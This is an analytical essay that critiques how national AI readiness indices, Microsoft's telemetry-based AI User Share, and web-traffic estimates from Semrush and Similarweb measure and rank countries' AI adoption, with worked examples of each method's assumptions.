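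Some governments openly aim for higher rankings. Levy Yeyati cites Saudi Arabia and dates its strategy to 2024, but the *National Strategy for Data & AI* dates from 2020. According to Saudipedia's *National Strategy for Data and AI (NSDAI)*, the 2030 targets include ranking among the top 15 countries in AI, the top ten in the Open Data Index and the top 20 for publications on data and AI. The country ranked 15th in the 2025 Government AI Readiness Index. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Earns Top Marks in Global AI Index for National Strategy* presented an earlier first place for government strategy as a national achievement.

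The Saudi newspaper Okaz credited the kingdom's position in the Global AI Index partly to initiatives that the state data authority launched during the measurement period. One of them lets start-ups verify customers' data electronically, which sounds useful whether or not it affected the ranking. The example therefore shows that officials and journalists watch the index, but not that anyone wasted money on it.

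UzDaily (2024) reported that a key objective of the strategy Uzbekistan approved that October was a top-50 place in the Government AI Readiness Index, along with ten AI laboratories and $1.5 billion in AI software and services. The government's entry in an OECD policy database cites a 17-place rise in 2024 as recognition of its efforts. *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (President of Uzbekistan, 2026) reports that the country had climbed 25 places to 62nd by August 2026. Uzbekistan scores 80.5 on policy capacity, above France's 77.5, but 47 on infrastructure, against France's 76. These scores are what one would expect if the government writes policy faster than it builds data centres, but also if it is simply doing the cheap things first.

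A rank is a poor target even for a government with good intentions, because it can change when nothing in the country has. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported the Philippines in 49th place, South Korea in eighth and Taiwan in 26th. When Oxford Insights corrected its errors a month later, the Philippines was 43rd, South Korea fifth and Taiwan 31st. The correction moved the Philippines up six places, almost as many as the seven it had reportedly gained over the year.

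The compilers have a reasonable defence. Iida and colleagues want the index to give governments practical recommendations, and they designed it so that a country with voluntary guidelines can do as well as one with an AI law. To get full marks for policy capacity, a country is meant to need funding and international cooperation as well as a written plan. They acknowledge that strategies are becoming common while many countries still lack dedicated funding. The new edition partly addresses Levy Yeyati's complaint that Brazil and Chile get little credit for their work on AI ethics and rights. Brazil ranks 22nd, ahead of Switzerland, and Chile matches the United States on policy capacity. Iida and colleagues also invite governments to submit evidence for the next edition, which should fill gaps in the data but may favour the governments that care most about their rank.

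The *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) likewise states that it aims to help governments identify gaps. There is some evidence that assessments can do this. *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments*, from GCSCC, a cybersecurity centre at the University of Oxford, describes a trial in Mongolia that ended with a report and recommendations to the government, and credits the trial with helping to shape national AI policy. The evidence consists of testimonials that the centre collected about its own project. The trial also produced no league table, so it supports using assessments to diagnose gaps more than to rank countries.

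### A replacement without a league table

Levy Yeyati proposes two instruments. The first, a Composite Readiness-Preparedness Index, would take the components of existing indices, drop those that overlap, rescale the rest from 0 to 1 and average them within six pillars. The second, an Adaptive AI Readiness Index, would have a common core covering infrastructure, skills and institutions. Each country would add modules that match its goals, such as research leadership or rural services, and set the weights after consulting businesses and citizens. The index would report progress towards those goals instead of ranks, and lenders would not attach conditions to it. Levy Yeyati suggests a 12-month pilot in Latin America, where he thinks existing indices miss innovation that happens informally, on mobile phones, or in Spanish and Portuguese.

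Without ranks, governments would have less reason to chase points. But a government that chooses its own modules and weights could choose flattering ones, and ministries would lose the comparison with neighbouring countries that helps them argue for funding. The composite would keep that comparison, and its adoption pillar would include AI use by firms. Levy Yeyati names the IMF, the OECD and Tortoise as sources for that pillar, but neither the IMF's AIPI nor Tortoise's Global AI Index measures how many firms use AI. He publishes no scores for the modular instrument or the composite, so nobody can yet check whether either would describe Latin America better.

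### Countries that score above expectation

A different way to make an index more useful is to compare each country with what one would expect of it. Mandon (2025), in *Beyond the AI Divide*, did this for the AIPI, and his is the study behind the World Bank's list of 24 overperformers. He measured economic complexity from each country's exports and research papers, and then fitted a straight line:

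AIPI = α + β × complexity + ε

Here α and β are the intercept and slope of the line, and ε is the gap between a country's actual and predicted scores. Across 125 countries, complexity accounts for 79% of the variation in the AIPI, or 70% when more populous countries get more weight. Mandon also fitted the line to 69 middle-income countries, where the share was 45%, and to 43 low- and lower-middle-income countries, where it was 70%.

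To make the list, a country had to lie above the line and score more than 0.7 in the worldwide comparison, 0.5 in the middle-income group or 0.4 in the poorest group. Suppose the line predicts 0.37 for one poor country, which scores 0.42, and 0.25 for another, which scores 0.38. Only the first makes the list, although the second exceeds its prediction by more than twice as much. Since roughly half of all countries lie above a fitted line, much of the selection depends on the thresholds.

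The World Bank article describes overperformance as evidence of deliberate policy choices, but ε includes every influence on a country's score that complexity doesn't capture, not only policy. Kazakhstan exports mostly oil, gas and minerals, and ranks 76th of 133 countries in export complexity and 121st of 130 in research complexity, so its predicted score is low and easy to exceed. Norway and Australia, also large exporters of raw materials, are on the list of overperformers. Estonia, with an AIPI of 0.76, is absent because Mandon lacked the complexity data.

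Another of Mandon's results also suggests that readiness does not depend mainly on current policy. He searched 67 historical, political and economic variables for the best predictors of the AIPI. Among the strongest were factors that governments can no longer change, including life expectancy, higher education and the size of the economy in 1960, an East Asian location and a Confucian heritage. Countries with more past coups and revolutions scored lower.

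The article advises starting with governance because it claims that regulation and ethics is the top driver of overperformance at every income level. That claim also has weak support. In Mandon's figures, regulation and ethics accounts for 30.1% of the overperformers' total score in the poorest group and 27.9% in the richest, but only 24.5% among upper-middle-income countries, where digital infrastructure accounts for 28.8%. Four equally strong dimensions would account for 25% each. The article also recommends a dedicated AI governance body, citing the Responsible AI Offices of Ghana and Rwanda, but the AIPI has no indicator for such offices, so opening one could raise a country's score only indirectly.

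Both sides of Mandon's equation describe conditions and contain no data on AI use. Japan is one of his ten high-income overperformers, although it ranks 48th in Microsoft's usage estimates for early 2026.

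## Usage estimated from device records

Many of the world's PCs run Windows and send usage records, or telemetry, back to Microsoft. The company can therefore count how many of its users visit AI sites, which no readiness index includes. Its AI User Share uses that count to estimate usage across whole countries. Misra and colleagues, who work at the company's AI for Good Lab, published the method in November 2025. Windows records don't cover phones, Macs or people without a computer, so most of the method consists of estimating usage among people Microsoft can't observe from the records of those it can.

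### From Windows records to a national percentage

Microsoft starts with the share of Windows users who visit at least one of 19 AI sites and apps. The list includes ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek and Midjourney, as well as Russian, Chinese and Korean services such as GigaChat, ERNIE Bot and CLOVA X. It omits Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, and coding tools such as Cursor. Misra and colleagues give no minimum time on an AI site, so a single visit appears to count as use.

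Before calculating the share, Microsoft drops users with less than 90 minutes of activity in the month, or about three minutes a day. The threshold counts all activity on the device, not just AI use. It removes people who rarely use their PC and whose AI use, if any, probably happens on a phone or another computer. Suppose Windows sends records for 1,000 people, and 200 of them fall below the threshold. If 10 of those 200 and 160 of the other 800 visit an AI site, the share is 17% before the filter and 20% after it. Later steps apply the 20% to all computer owners, including occasional users, which probably raises the estimate a little.

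Many Windows users refuse to send diagnostic data, especially in parts of Europe. Where the opt-in rate (the share of users who agree to send it) is above the world average, Microsoft keeps the country's raw share. Where it is below, the company mixes the raw share with the world average:

adjusted share = raw share × r + world average × (1 − r)

Here r is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If a country has half the average opt-in rate and a raw share of 40%, and the world average share is 20%, its adjusted share is 40% × 0.5 + 20% × 0.5, or 30%. With a quarter of the average opt-in rate, its adjusted share would be 25%, even if people there used AI just as much.

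The adjustment moves estimates for thinly covered countries towards the world average, which lowers the figures for Europe's high-use countries. Pulling noisy estimates towards an average is standard, but the world average is an odd choice for Norway or France, since nearly all rich countries have above-average AI use. An average of countries with similar incomes would have distorted their figures less. Misra and colleagues publish no opt-in rates, so outsiders can't undo the adjustment. Most countries ahead of the United States are European, so the adjustment makes the American shortfall look smaller than it is, unless Americans also opt in at unusually low rates.

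Next, Microsoft estimates how many people have a computer. It divides the number of Windows devices active each month by Windows' market share, as measured by the web analytics firm StatCounter, and then by the working-age population. Suppose our country has 6.75 million active Windows devices, Windows has 75% of the market, and 20 million people are of working age. That makes 9 million devices, or 0.45 per working-age person. Microsoft then rescales this ratio so that the country with the lowest ratio gets 0.1 and the country at the 90th percentile (the level that only a tenth of countries exceed) gets 1. If those two countries have ratios of 0.05 and 0.85, ours is halfway between them and gets 0.55.

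The method uses that 0.55 as the share of people who have a computer, although the number only describes the country's position relative to others. It treats every working-age person in the top tenth of countries as having a computer, and it assigns the bottom country 10% ownership, whatever the true share. It also counts someone with a work laptop and a home PC as two devices.

Microsoft accounts for phones using another StatCounter figure, the ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic in each country. If the ratio is 1.2, it assumes that 1.2 people use AI on a phone for every one who uses it on a computer. Finally, it subtracts people who do both, assuming that someone who uses AI on a computer is no more likely than anyone else to use it on a phone.

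| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Windows users who use AI | from telemetry | 40% |
| After the opt-in adjustment | 40% × 0.5 + 20% × 0.5 | 30% |
| People who use AI on a computer | 30% × 0.55 | 16.5% |
| People who use AI on a phone | 16.5% × 1.2 | 19.8% |
| People who use both | 16.5% × 19.8% | 3.3% |
| AI User Share | 16.5% + 19.8% − 3.3% | 33% |

In this example, more than half of the users are people whom Microsoft never observed. Raising the traffic ratio from 1.2 to 2 would increase the AI User Share to 44% with no change in the telemetry. Misra and colleagues assume that AI use divides between phones and computers in the same way as web traffic, and they acknowledge that this is hard to verify. They also replace any ratio more than 1.8 times the regional average with the average itself. If the regional average is 1, a country with a ratio of 1.79 would get an AI User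 Share of 41%, while an otherwise identical country with a ratio of 1.81 would get 30%.

The assumption about overlap is implausible, as Misra and colleagues partly concede, though they expect it to cause only a slight overestimate. In the example, it implies that only about one in five people who use AI on a computer also use it on a phone. If two thirds did, the AI User Share would be 25% instead of 33%. The assumption inflates every country's figure, some more than others, so it affects the level more than the ranking.

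The method also assumes that Mac users use AI at the same rate as Windows users. Macs are more common in the United States than in most countries, so if Mac users use AI more than Windows users do, Microsoft's estimate for the United States is too low.

### Countries that share a figure

Microsoft publishes an AI usage percentage for 147 economies, but only 111 have their own estimate. The company groups the others into regions because they have fewer than 2 million people or too few device records, and gives every member of a group the same figure. Twelve West African countries, from Nigeria to Guinea-Bissau, all had 8.7% in June 2025 and 9.3% half a year later. Turkmenistan had the same 5.2% as Afghanistan, although its GDP per head is about 20 times higher. Estonia, one of the leaders on the AIPI, is below the population threshold and does not appear.

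These regional figures are too crude for comparisons between countries. Misra and colleagues also divide each country's AI User Share by the percentage of its population that is online, to estimate use among people with internet access. For Uganda, they divide an East African average of 6.4% by Uganda's own low level of internet access, which gives 66%, above the 61% for Singapore and the 59% for the United Arab Emirates. Tests of whether readiness predicts usage should therefore leave out the 36 economies with regional figures, because their identical values contain no information about differences within a region.

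### From June 2025 to mid-2026

In the first ranking, for June 2025, European countries held 18 of the top 30 places. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore led with about 59% each, followed by Norway at 45%. The United States was 23rd. Only 1.5 percentage points separated Denmark in 19th place from Costa Rica in 30th.

| Economy | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
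|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | nearly 50% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 44.6% | 48.4% | nearly 50% |
| France | 40.9% | 44.0% | 47.8% | nearly 50% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| Denmark | 26.6% | 28.7% | 31.2% | – |
| Germany | 26.5% | 28.6% | 31.1% | – |
| Poland | 26.4% | 28.5% | 31.0% | – |
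| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, and most of those for early 2026 come from Microsoft's next report. The last column comes from news coverage of the latest release, from September 2026. RYT9's Thai news item *Microsoft reports continued growth in Gen AI use worldwide* (2026) and Al Bayan both give 73.3% for the Emirates. Ifeng printed 70.1%, the first-quarter figure.

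Microsoft wrote that the United States had "finally started to move up" the ranking in early 2026. It gained three places by passing Denmark, Germany and Poland, each of which went from less than half a point ahead of it to less than half a point behind. Microsoft publishes no margins of error, but differences this small are probably well within them. The growth rate is more informative than the change in rank. The American share grew by about 25% in a year, the same as the world's, so the United States is not catching up with the leaders. The American level also looks low beside the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* introduced the company's first estimates for states and counties, which may eventually show whether a few regions hold the average down.

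Estimated usage in Denmark, Germany and Poland rose by the same 2.1 points in the second half of 2025 and the same 2.5 points in the next quarter, although Poland's GDP per head is about a third of Denmark's. Low opt-in rates could produce this pattern, because the world average would then make up much of each country's figure. Actual use could also have grown by similar amounts, and the published data can't separate the two explanations. This uncertainty matters most for Denmark, which Misra and colleagues name as an underperformer.

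Microsoft presents the figures as evidence of a widening gap between the Global North and the Global South. Between the first half of 2025 and mid-2026, the share rose from 22.9% to 28.8% in the North and from 13.1% to 16.2% in the South, so the gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 points. In relative terms, the share grew by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the ratio between them barely changed. If the South kept growing at nearly the same rate as the North from a lower base, the gap in points would keep widening for years before it could close.

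Microsoft wrote that roughly one in six people worldwide were using AI at the end of 2025. Its estimate of 16.3% covers only people aged 15 to 64, so the share of the whole population is lower unless children and people over 64 use AI at least as much.

### Income and internet access

Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the AI User Share and GDP per head across all countries. Denmark and the United States both fell below the fitted trend line. The researchers list possible reasons, including public sentiment, education, the use of AI at work and regulation, but test none of them.

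The paper notes that the relationship between income and usage flattens at higher incomes, with usage in most rich countries between 25% and 45%. Its table suggests that the relationship disappears, since the rank correlation calculated from it for the 20 economies with a GDP per head above $40,000 is -0.04. Switzerland, the United States and Denmark are among the seven richest of the 20 but rank 14th, 19th and 17th on usage. France and New Zealand are the two poorest and rank fifth and sixth. A narrow range of incomes weakens any correlation, and 20 countries is a small sample, but income does little to explain how rich countries rank on usage in this table.

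Countries with almost identical incomes can differ greatly in AI use. South Korea, Spain, Kuwait and Japan all had a GDP per head of between $33,000 and $34,000 in the paper's data. In June 2025, 39.7% of working-age people in Spain used AI, compared with 25.9% in South Korea, 17.7% in Kuwait and 16.7% in Japan. Jordan, with a GDP per head of $4,456, had a usage rate of 25.4%, less than a percentage point below that of the United States, where GDP per head was $82,769.

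Limited internet access explains much of the low AI use in poorer countries. Dividing AI User Share by the share of people online raises it from 12% to 34% in Zambia and from 10% to 33% in Pakistan, both above the 28% for Americans who are online. Misra and colleagues made the same adjustment for the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among the 111 that have their own estimates. AI User Share in these 15 averaged 9%, against 17% for the wider set. Among people online, it averaged 23%, against 20% in the other countries. The researchers conclude that the main barrier is access rather than lack of demand.

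That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers behind it are among the weakest in the paper. People who are online in Zambia probably have more money and schooling than those who aren't, and Misra and colleagues accept that newly connected people may take up AI more slowly. The method also favours countries with few computers. Suppose 25% of Windows users in such a country use AI and the device scale gives it the minimum of 0.1. The method then estimates that 2.5% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If mobile traffic is four times desktop traffic, the formula adds 10% for phones, and the total is about 12% after subtracting the overlap. Most of that estimate comes from the traffic ratio and the artificial minimum, which would count 10% of people as computer owners even if the true figure were 3%.

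As an outside check, Misra and colleagues looked at search data and found high interest in ChatGPT in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama. They argue that this supports their finding of strong demand in developing countries. But they estimate that only 12% of Sri Lankans who are online use AI, well below the average of 20% for better-connected countries. Either the search data or the telemetry must be misleading for Sri Lanka. The search data they link to covers a single day.

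Internet access accounts for a large part of the difference in AI use between rich and poor regions. According to Microsoft, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North used AI in early 2026, and 90.1% of the population was online. In the Global South, the figures were 15.4% and 65.7%. The share of people using AI was therefore 1.8 times as high in the North as in the South overall, but 1.3 times as high among people online. Access can't explain much of the difference between Spain and Japan, where most people are online.

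### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan show how quickly a country's position can change while its infrastructure and institutions remain much the same. South Korea's AI User Share rose by 57% between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and Japan's by 48%. South Korea climbed from 25th place to 12th, and Japan had climbed from 56th to 48th by early 2026.

Microsoft's main explanation is that AI tools became much better at Korean and Japanese. Microsoft reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16 on a benchmark based on South Korea's college entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and South Korea's AI User Share rose by almost five points in the second half of the year. For Japanese, Microsoft used MMLU, a test of knowledge in many academic subjects. GPT-3.5 answered 50% of the questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in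 English, while GPT-4o answered 80% correctly in Japanese and 89% in English. On a harder version, GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. A tool that often misunderstands its users is of little use to them, so it makes sense that better language support would bring in more people.

The timing fits South Korea better than Japan. By Microsoft's dates, the large improvement in Japanese had arrived by August 2024, but Japan's AI User Share was only 16.7% in mid-2025. Its fastest growth came in early 2026, when it gained 3.4 points in a quarter. That was a little over twice the global gain of 1.5 points, though Microsoft describes it as more than three times the global rate. People may need time to notice that a tool has improved, and Microsoft also mentions new national policies and a wider choice of AI products in Japan.

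For South Korea, Microsoft adds two other explanations. One is government policy, including a new national AI strategy committee in September 2025 and plans for more AI-focused science high schools. The committee might have had some early effect, but schools announced in late 2025 cannot have raised use by December. The other is a craze in April 2025 for ChatGPT pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. According to Microsoft, the pictures introduced AI to millions of new users, and many went on to try other features. No readiness index would capture a craze like this.

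Evidence for the language explanation from other countries is mixed. Twelve of the 15 economies with the fastest growth between June 2025 and early 2026 were in Asia, including Thailand at 36%. Microsoft uses a 14-language version of MMLU to illustrate AI's progress in other languages. But that benchmark covers none of the main languages of Mongolia, Laos and Kyrgyzstan, which were also among the 15. It does cover Bengali and Swahili, yet in the second half of 2025 Bangladesh gained only 0.6 points and Kenya 0.3, perhaps because fewer people there are online. According to the South Korean news site DigitalToday, Microsoft also attributes the growth in Asia to infrastructure, national strategies and consumer acceptance. Microsoft has not estimated how much each factor contributed.

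Although poor language support can keep AI use down, good support does not ensure high use. AI tools worked best in English from the start, yet the United States trailed Spain, France and Hungary in AI use in 2025.

### Weak coverage and a commercial interest

Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited records from Russia and Iran, and to some extent from China. Their estimates for the second half of 2025 were 8.0% for Russia, 10.7% for Iran and 16.3% for China. They also report that China's AI User Share rose from 8% to 20%, or about 195 million people, after DeepSeek launched a new model in January 2025. But the table in the same paper gives China 15.4%, probably because it averages data going back to late 2024. If 20% was right for mid-2025, then either use fell in the following half-year or Microsoft calculated the 20% and 16.3% figures differently.

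China has nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, so an error of 10 percentage points there would change the world figure by almost 2 points, more than the global growth Microsoft reported in either of the first two quarters of 2026. Microsoft also reported that DeepSeek is strongest in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, which include the countries where Microsoft has the least data. Correcting underestimates in China, Russia or Iran could only lower the United States' rank, so such errors would not explain why that rank is low.

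Microsoft also makes money from the AI use it measures. It sells Copilot, has invested heavily in OpenAI, and increasingly charges by use. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reported that the number of Copilot customers actively using credits through usage-based billing grew by more than 75% in the quarter that ended in September 2026. The rankings come from the AI Economy Institute, which Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes as the company's "flagship think tank". A government worried about its ranking may buy more AI or train more people to use it, and Microsoft stands to gain from both.

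Microsoft's commercial interest gives it little reason to put Norway ahead of the United States, but is more likely to affect the overall level of the estimates and how they are interpreted. The 90-minute filter, the minimum for device ownership and the treatment of overlap all raise the estimates, though each also has a technical justification. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in South Korea and Japan to improvements in models from OpenAI, its partner. Its advice that governments invest in infrastructure and skills may well be sound, but it matches what the company sells.

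Microsoft publishes its method and national estimates, but outsiders can't check the telemetry, the opt-in rates or the scaling factors for each country. Misra and colleagues are reassured that their top five countries also rank in the top 20 of other AI indices, including the Government AI Readiness Index. That check covers only countries with high usage. A check in the opposite direction would have been less reassuring, because the United States came first on the readiness index and 23rd in their ranking. They suggest that future versions could add mobile app data and web traffic estimates from firms such as Semrush and Similarweb, which would reduce the dependence on Windows.

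## Usage estimated from web traffic and search interest

Firms such as Semrush and Similarweb estimate how many people visit any given website, using data that don't depend on Windows. Economists have used these estimates to compare AI use across countries. At the World Bank, Liu and Wang (2024) added up Semrush's estimates for 40 AI tools in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, and Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) covered 60 in an update with the same title. The OECD has built a similar measure from Similarweb's figures. Like Microsoft's measure, these all extrapolate from people the firms can observe to people they can't, but they start from different people, so they should make errors in different places.

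### From a panel to a national estimate

Semrush estimates web traffic from a panel of more than 200 million internet users in over 190 countries and regions, who have agreed to anonymous tracking. Hundreds of other companies supply these users' browsing records, known as clickstream data. Semrush removes anomalies and people who are rarely online, since someone who browses once a month will probably visit Google and little else. A neural network then estimates total visits to each site. If the panel has 50,000 members in a country with 10 million internet users, and 2,000 of those members open ChatGPT in a month, simple scaling gives 400,000 users. The network adjusts such figures for differences between the panel and the population, but outsiders can't see by how much.

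Similarweb recruits its own panel through consumer products that record what people do on their devices. It adds visitor statistics shared by millions of websites and apps, data from partners such as internet providers, and public information, including each country's population. Similarweb expects its estimates to follow the same trend as a website's own records, but not to match them exactly.

Even the trend can mislead over short periods. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines Similarweb's daily figures for clicks from Google and Bing to 7,791 popular websites. Google had a worldwide disruption on May 1, 2024, and Bing was down for several hours on May 23. Clicks from each search engine should have dropped on those days, but Similarweb's figures show no clear dip on either.

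One explanation is smoothing. If a firm mixes the latest observations with a forecast based on past traffic, and the forecast gets 60% of the weight, a real fall of 50% appears as a fall of 20%. A firm may also estimate a poorly observed source of traffic partly from better observed ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan advise against using such data to establish causes but consider them suitable for benchmarking and description. Comparing levels of use across countries is description, so their warning applies more to questions like whether a new model raised use in South Korea. But if the firms also estimate use in thinly covered countries from the behaviour of similar ones, their figures will follow national income more closely than actual use does. Neither firm publishes enough detail to rule this out.

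### Apps, built-in AI and misplaced users

Semrush counts visits from phone browsers and some activity inside apps, but the OECD's measure leaves out apps. A student in Jakarta who uses only the ChatGPT app may therefore go uncounted, while an office worker in Warsaw who uses the website is counted. Liu and Wang found that mobile devices accounted for less than half of ChatGPT's traffic, against more than 80% of Google's. They concluded that people use ChatGPT mainly for work and study, and a 40% drop in visits at weekends supports this. However, poor coverage of apps would also lower the mobile share, and it would reduce usage figures most in countries where people's only computer is a phone.

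Traffic to AI websites also excludes AI inside other products, such as the summaries above Google's search results. It also leaves out software that reaches a model through a programming interface (API), as when a bank runs its customer chatbot on an OpenAI model. Liu and colleagues note that such use is growing quickly and may be distributed differently across countries. If American companies lead in it, web traffic understates American use in particular.

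The largest gap in the traffic data is China. Semrush observes traffic best where people use Google, and most Chinese people use Baidu. Semrush estimated 1.5 million visits to Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2024, and Baidu reported more than 200 million users the following month.

Similarweb's data has gaps for small countries. The OECD's measure has no figures for Costa Rica, Estonia, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Senegal or Slovenia. A separate OECD market study also could not filter Similarweb's data for Latvia or Lithuania. These gaps matter because Semrush estimates that Luxembourg, Malta and Lithuania ranked second, third and fourth in the world for ChatGPT visits per internet user in April 2025.

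Semrush does cover small countries, but it can assign visits to the wrong country. It locates a visitor by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A virtual private network (VPN) routes a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so a user in Shanghai, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, may appear to be in Singapore or Tokyo. Suppose a small country's 400,000 internet users make 500,000 visits a month, and outsiders make another 300,000 through servers there. The estimate would then rise from 1.25 to 2 visits per user. The same 300,000 visits would not visibly change the estimate for Germany, which has far more internet users.

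Liu and Wang's ranking for March 2024 may contain such cases. The British Virgin Islands ranked third in the world in visits per person aged 15 to 64, ahead of Estonia and Canada, and Guam ranked fifth. Similarweb says it collects no IP addresses, so it must locate people in some other way, and VPNs may distort its figures differently from figures based on IP addresses.

### The World Bank's two snapshots

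Liu and Wang estimated that the 40 most popular generative AI tools received nearly 3 billion visits in March 2024, 82.5% of them to ChatGPT. The United States made the most visits to ChatGPT, followed by India, Brazil, the Philippines and Indonesia. Middle-income countries accounted for more than half of all traffic, which suggested that AI was spreading well beyond rich countries. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1%.

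The headline finding no longer holds in Semrush's revised data. For their update, Liu and colleagues downloaded the whole series again in June 2025, after Semrush had changed its estimation method. In the new data, middle-income countries made about 45% of visits in April 2024, and high-income countries 55%. The one-month gap between the old and new figures can't explain the difference. Vietnam's ChatGPT visits were 54.7 million for March in the old data and 30 million for April in the new data, and Estonia's visits per internet user fell from 2.1 to 1.1. Liu and colleagues advise caution in comparing figures from different downloads. Outsiders have to pay to compare them, because Semrush's licence prevents the World Bank from releasing the traffic figures.

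In the new data, high-income countries' share of visits rose from 55% to nearly 60% by April 2025. The update also separates how many people use ChatGPT from how often they use it. The third column of figures below is the product of the first two.

| Countries by income, April 2025 | Internet users who use ChatGPT | Monthly visits per ChatGPT user | Monthly visits per internet user |
|---|---|---|---|
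| High | 24% | 8.0 | 1.95 |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% | 7.8 | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Low | 0.7% | 12.4 | 0.08 |

Almost all of the difference in ChatGPT use between rich and poor countries is in penetration. Users in the top three income groups visit ChatGPT about eight times a month, and users in the poorest countries visit more often. Liu and colleagues suggest that the few users in the poorest countries are mostly students and professionals with a strong reason to overcome the cost, and that ChatGPT replaces tutors and software they can't afford. Some may also ask questions for people without access.

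The divide in penetration is much wider than in Microsoft's estimates, which put AI use among people online only 1.3 times as high in the Global North as in the South in early 2026. The country groups and dates differ, but what each method covers probably explains more of the difference. Microsoft assumes that AI use on phones follows general web traffic, which raises its figures for countries with few computers. Semrush misses some app use in those countries.

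China also lowers the upper-middle-income figure. The group's 130 million ChatGPT users and 5.8% penetration imply about 2.2 billion internet users, roughly half of them in China. Without China, the group's penetration would be close to 11%. The averaging method can matter as much. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an online atlas page that draws on the same research, reports that high-income countries had nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user as low-income countries in May 2025, and three times as many as upper-middle-income countries. The update's April figures give ratios of about 24 and 4. Giving each country equal weight in the average could produce differences like these.

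Liu and colleagues also tested how the increase in use over the year related to income. For ChatGPT visits in 153 countries, they estimated:

log(visits added per person) = −4.893 + 0.623 × log(GDP per person) + 0.031 × internet users (% of population) + 0.002 × broadband speed

Among countries with the same internet use and broadband speed, a country with 10% higher income added about 6% more visits per person. One extra percentage point of internet use was associated with about 3% more visits, while broadband speed made no detectable difference. The three variables account for 67% of the variation. The income coefficient is 0.611 when the number of users replaces visits as the outcome. For visits to Gemini and Claude, the income coefficients are 0.792 and 0.628.

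Liu and colleagues describe the result as GDP per person predicting growth, but their model uses the number of visits added rather than the rate of increase. Suppose a rich country goes from 1 visit per person to 2, and a poor one from 0.1 to 0.3. The rich country added five times as many visits per person, although use doubled there and tripled in the poor country. Low-income countries had the fastest percentage growth, with visits per internet user up 270% in a year against 119% in high-income countries. The difference between chatbots and Google Search is also hard to interpret. Google's income coefficient is only 0.157, but Liu and colleagues used the rate of increase for Google because its traffic fell in some countries.

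In their 2024 study, Liu and Wang related monthly ChatGPT visits in about 178 economies to income, population, internet use and the share of young adults. Economies with 1% higher GDP per person had about 0.54% more visits. When Liu and Wang added broadband, the structure of the economy, literacy and digital skills, the figure fell to 0.03%, which is indistinguishable from zero. This suggests that income matters mostly through the kinds of conditions that readiness indices score. But they filled gaps in their data with values predicted from income and population, so some of the added variables partly reflect income. English-speaking countries had about 25% more ChatGPT visits than otherwise similar countries but not more Google visits, which fits Microsoft's view that language support affects AI use.

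Semrush's country figures provide a check on Microsoft's. The table shows Microsoft's figures as percentages of people aged 15 to 64 in the first half of 2025, and Semrush's as percentages of internet users in April 2025.

| Country | Microsoft: people who use AI | Semrush: people who use ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 75.2% |
| Norway | 45.3% | 39.2% |
| Ireland | 41.7% | 41.2% |
| Denmark | 26.6% | 42.4% |
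| Poland | 26.4% | 29.2% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.9% |

At least 27 countries had a higher share of ChatGPT users than the United States in Semrush's estimates, and the United States ranked 25th on visits per internet user. Americans averaged 8.2 visits a month, close to the world average of 8.0, so they don't make up for the lower share by using ChatGPT more often. The low American rank is therefore not a result of Microsoft's reliance on Windows.

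Microsoft's researchers named Denmark as an underperformer, but it ranks fifth on Semrush's visits per internet user, about where its readiness score would put it. This strengthens the suspicion that Microsoft's adjustment for users who decline to send data lowered Denmark's figure. By contrast, France and the United Arab Emirates were among Microsoft's leaders but are not in Semrush's top 30. Either at least one of the two sources is badly wrong about the Emirates, or people there mostly use AI through apps and products that Semrush doesn't observe.

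### One set of visits, three rankings

Some disagreements about who leads in AI use come from the choice of denominator. Liu and colleagues list each country's chatbot visits for April 2025 and its share of world GDP. The table below uses their figures and approximate populations of 340 million for the United States, 1.45 billion for India, 212 million for Brazil and 6 million for Singapore.

| Country | Chatbot visits in the month | Visits per person | Share of world chatbot visits ÷ share of world GDP |
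|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 917 million | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| India | 438 million | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Brazil | 272 million | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Singapore | 43 million | 7.2 | 1.6 |

The United States ranks first by total visits, followed by India, Brazil and Singapore. Per person, the order is Singapore, the United States, Brazil and India. Relative to GDP, it is Brazil, India, Singapore and the United States. Dividing by population moves Singapore from last to first, and dividing by GDP moves the United States from first to last.

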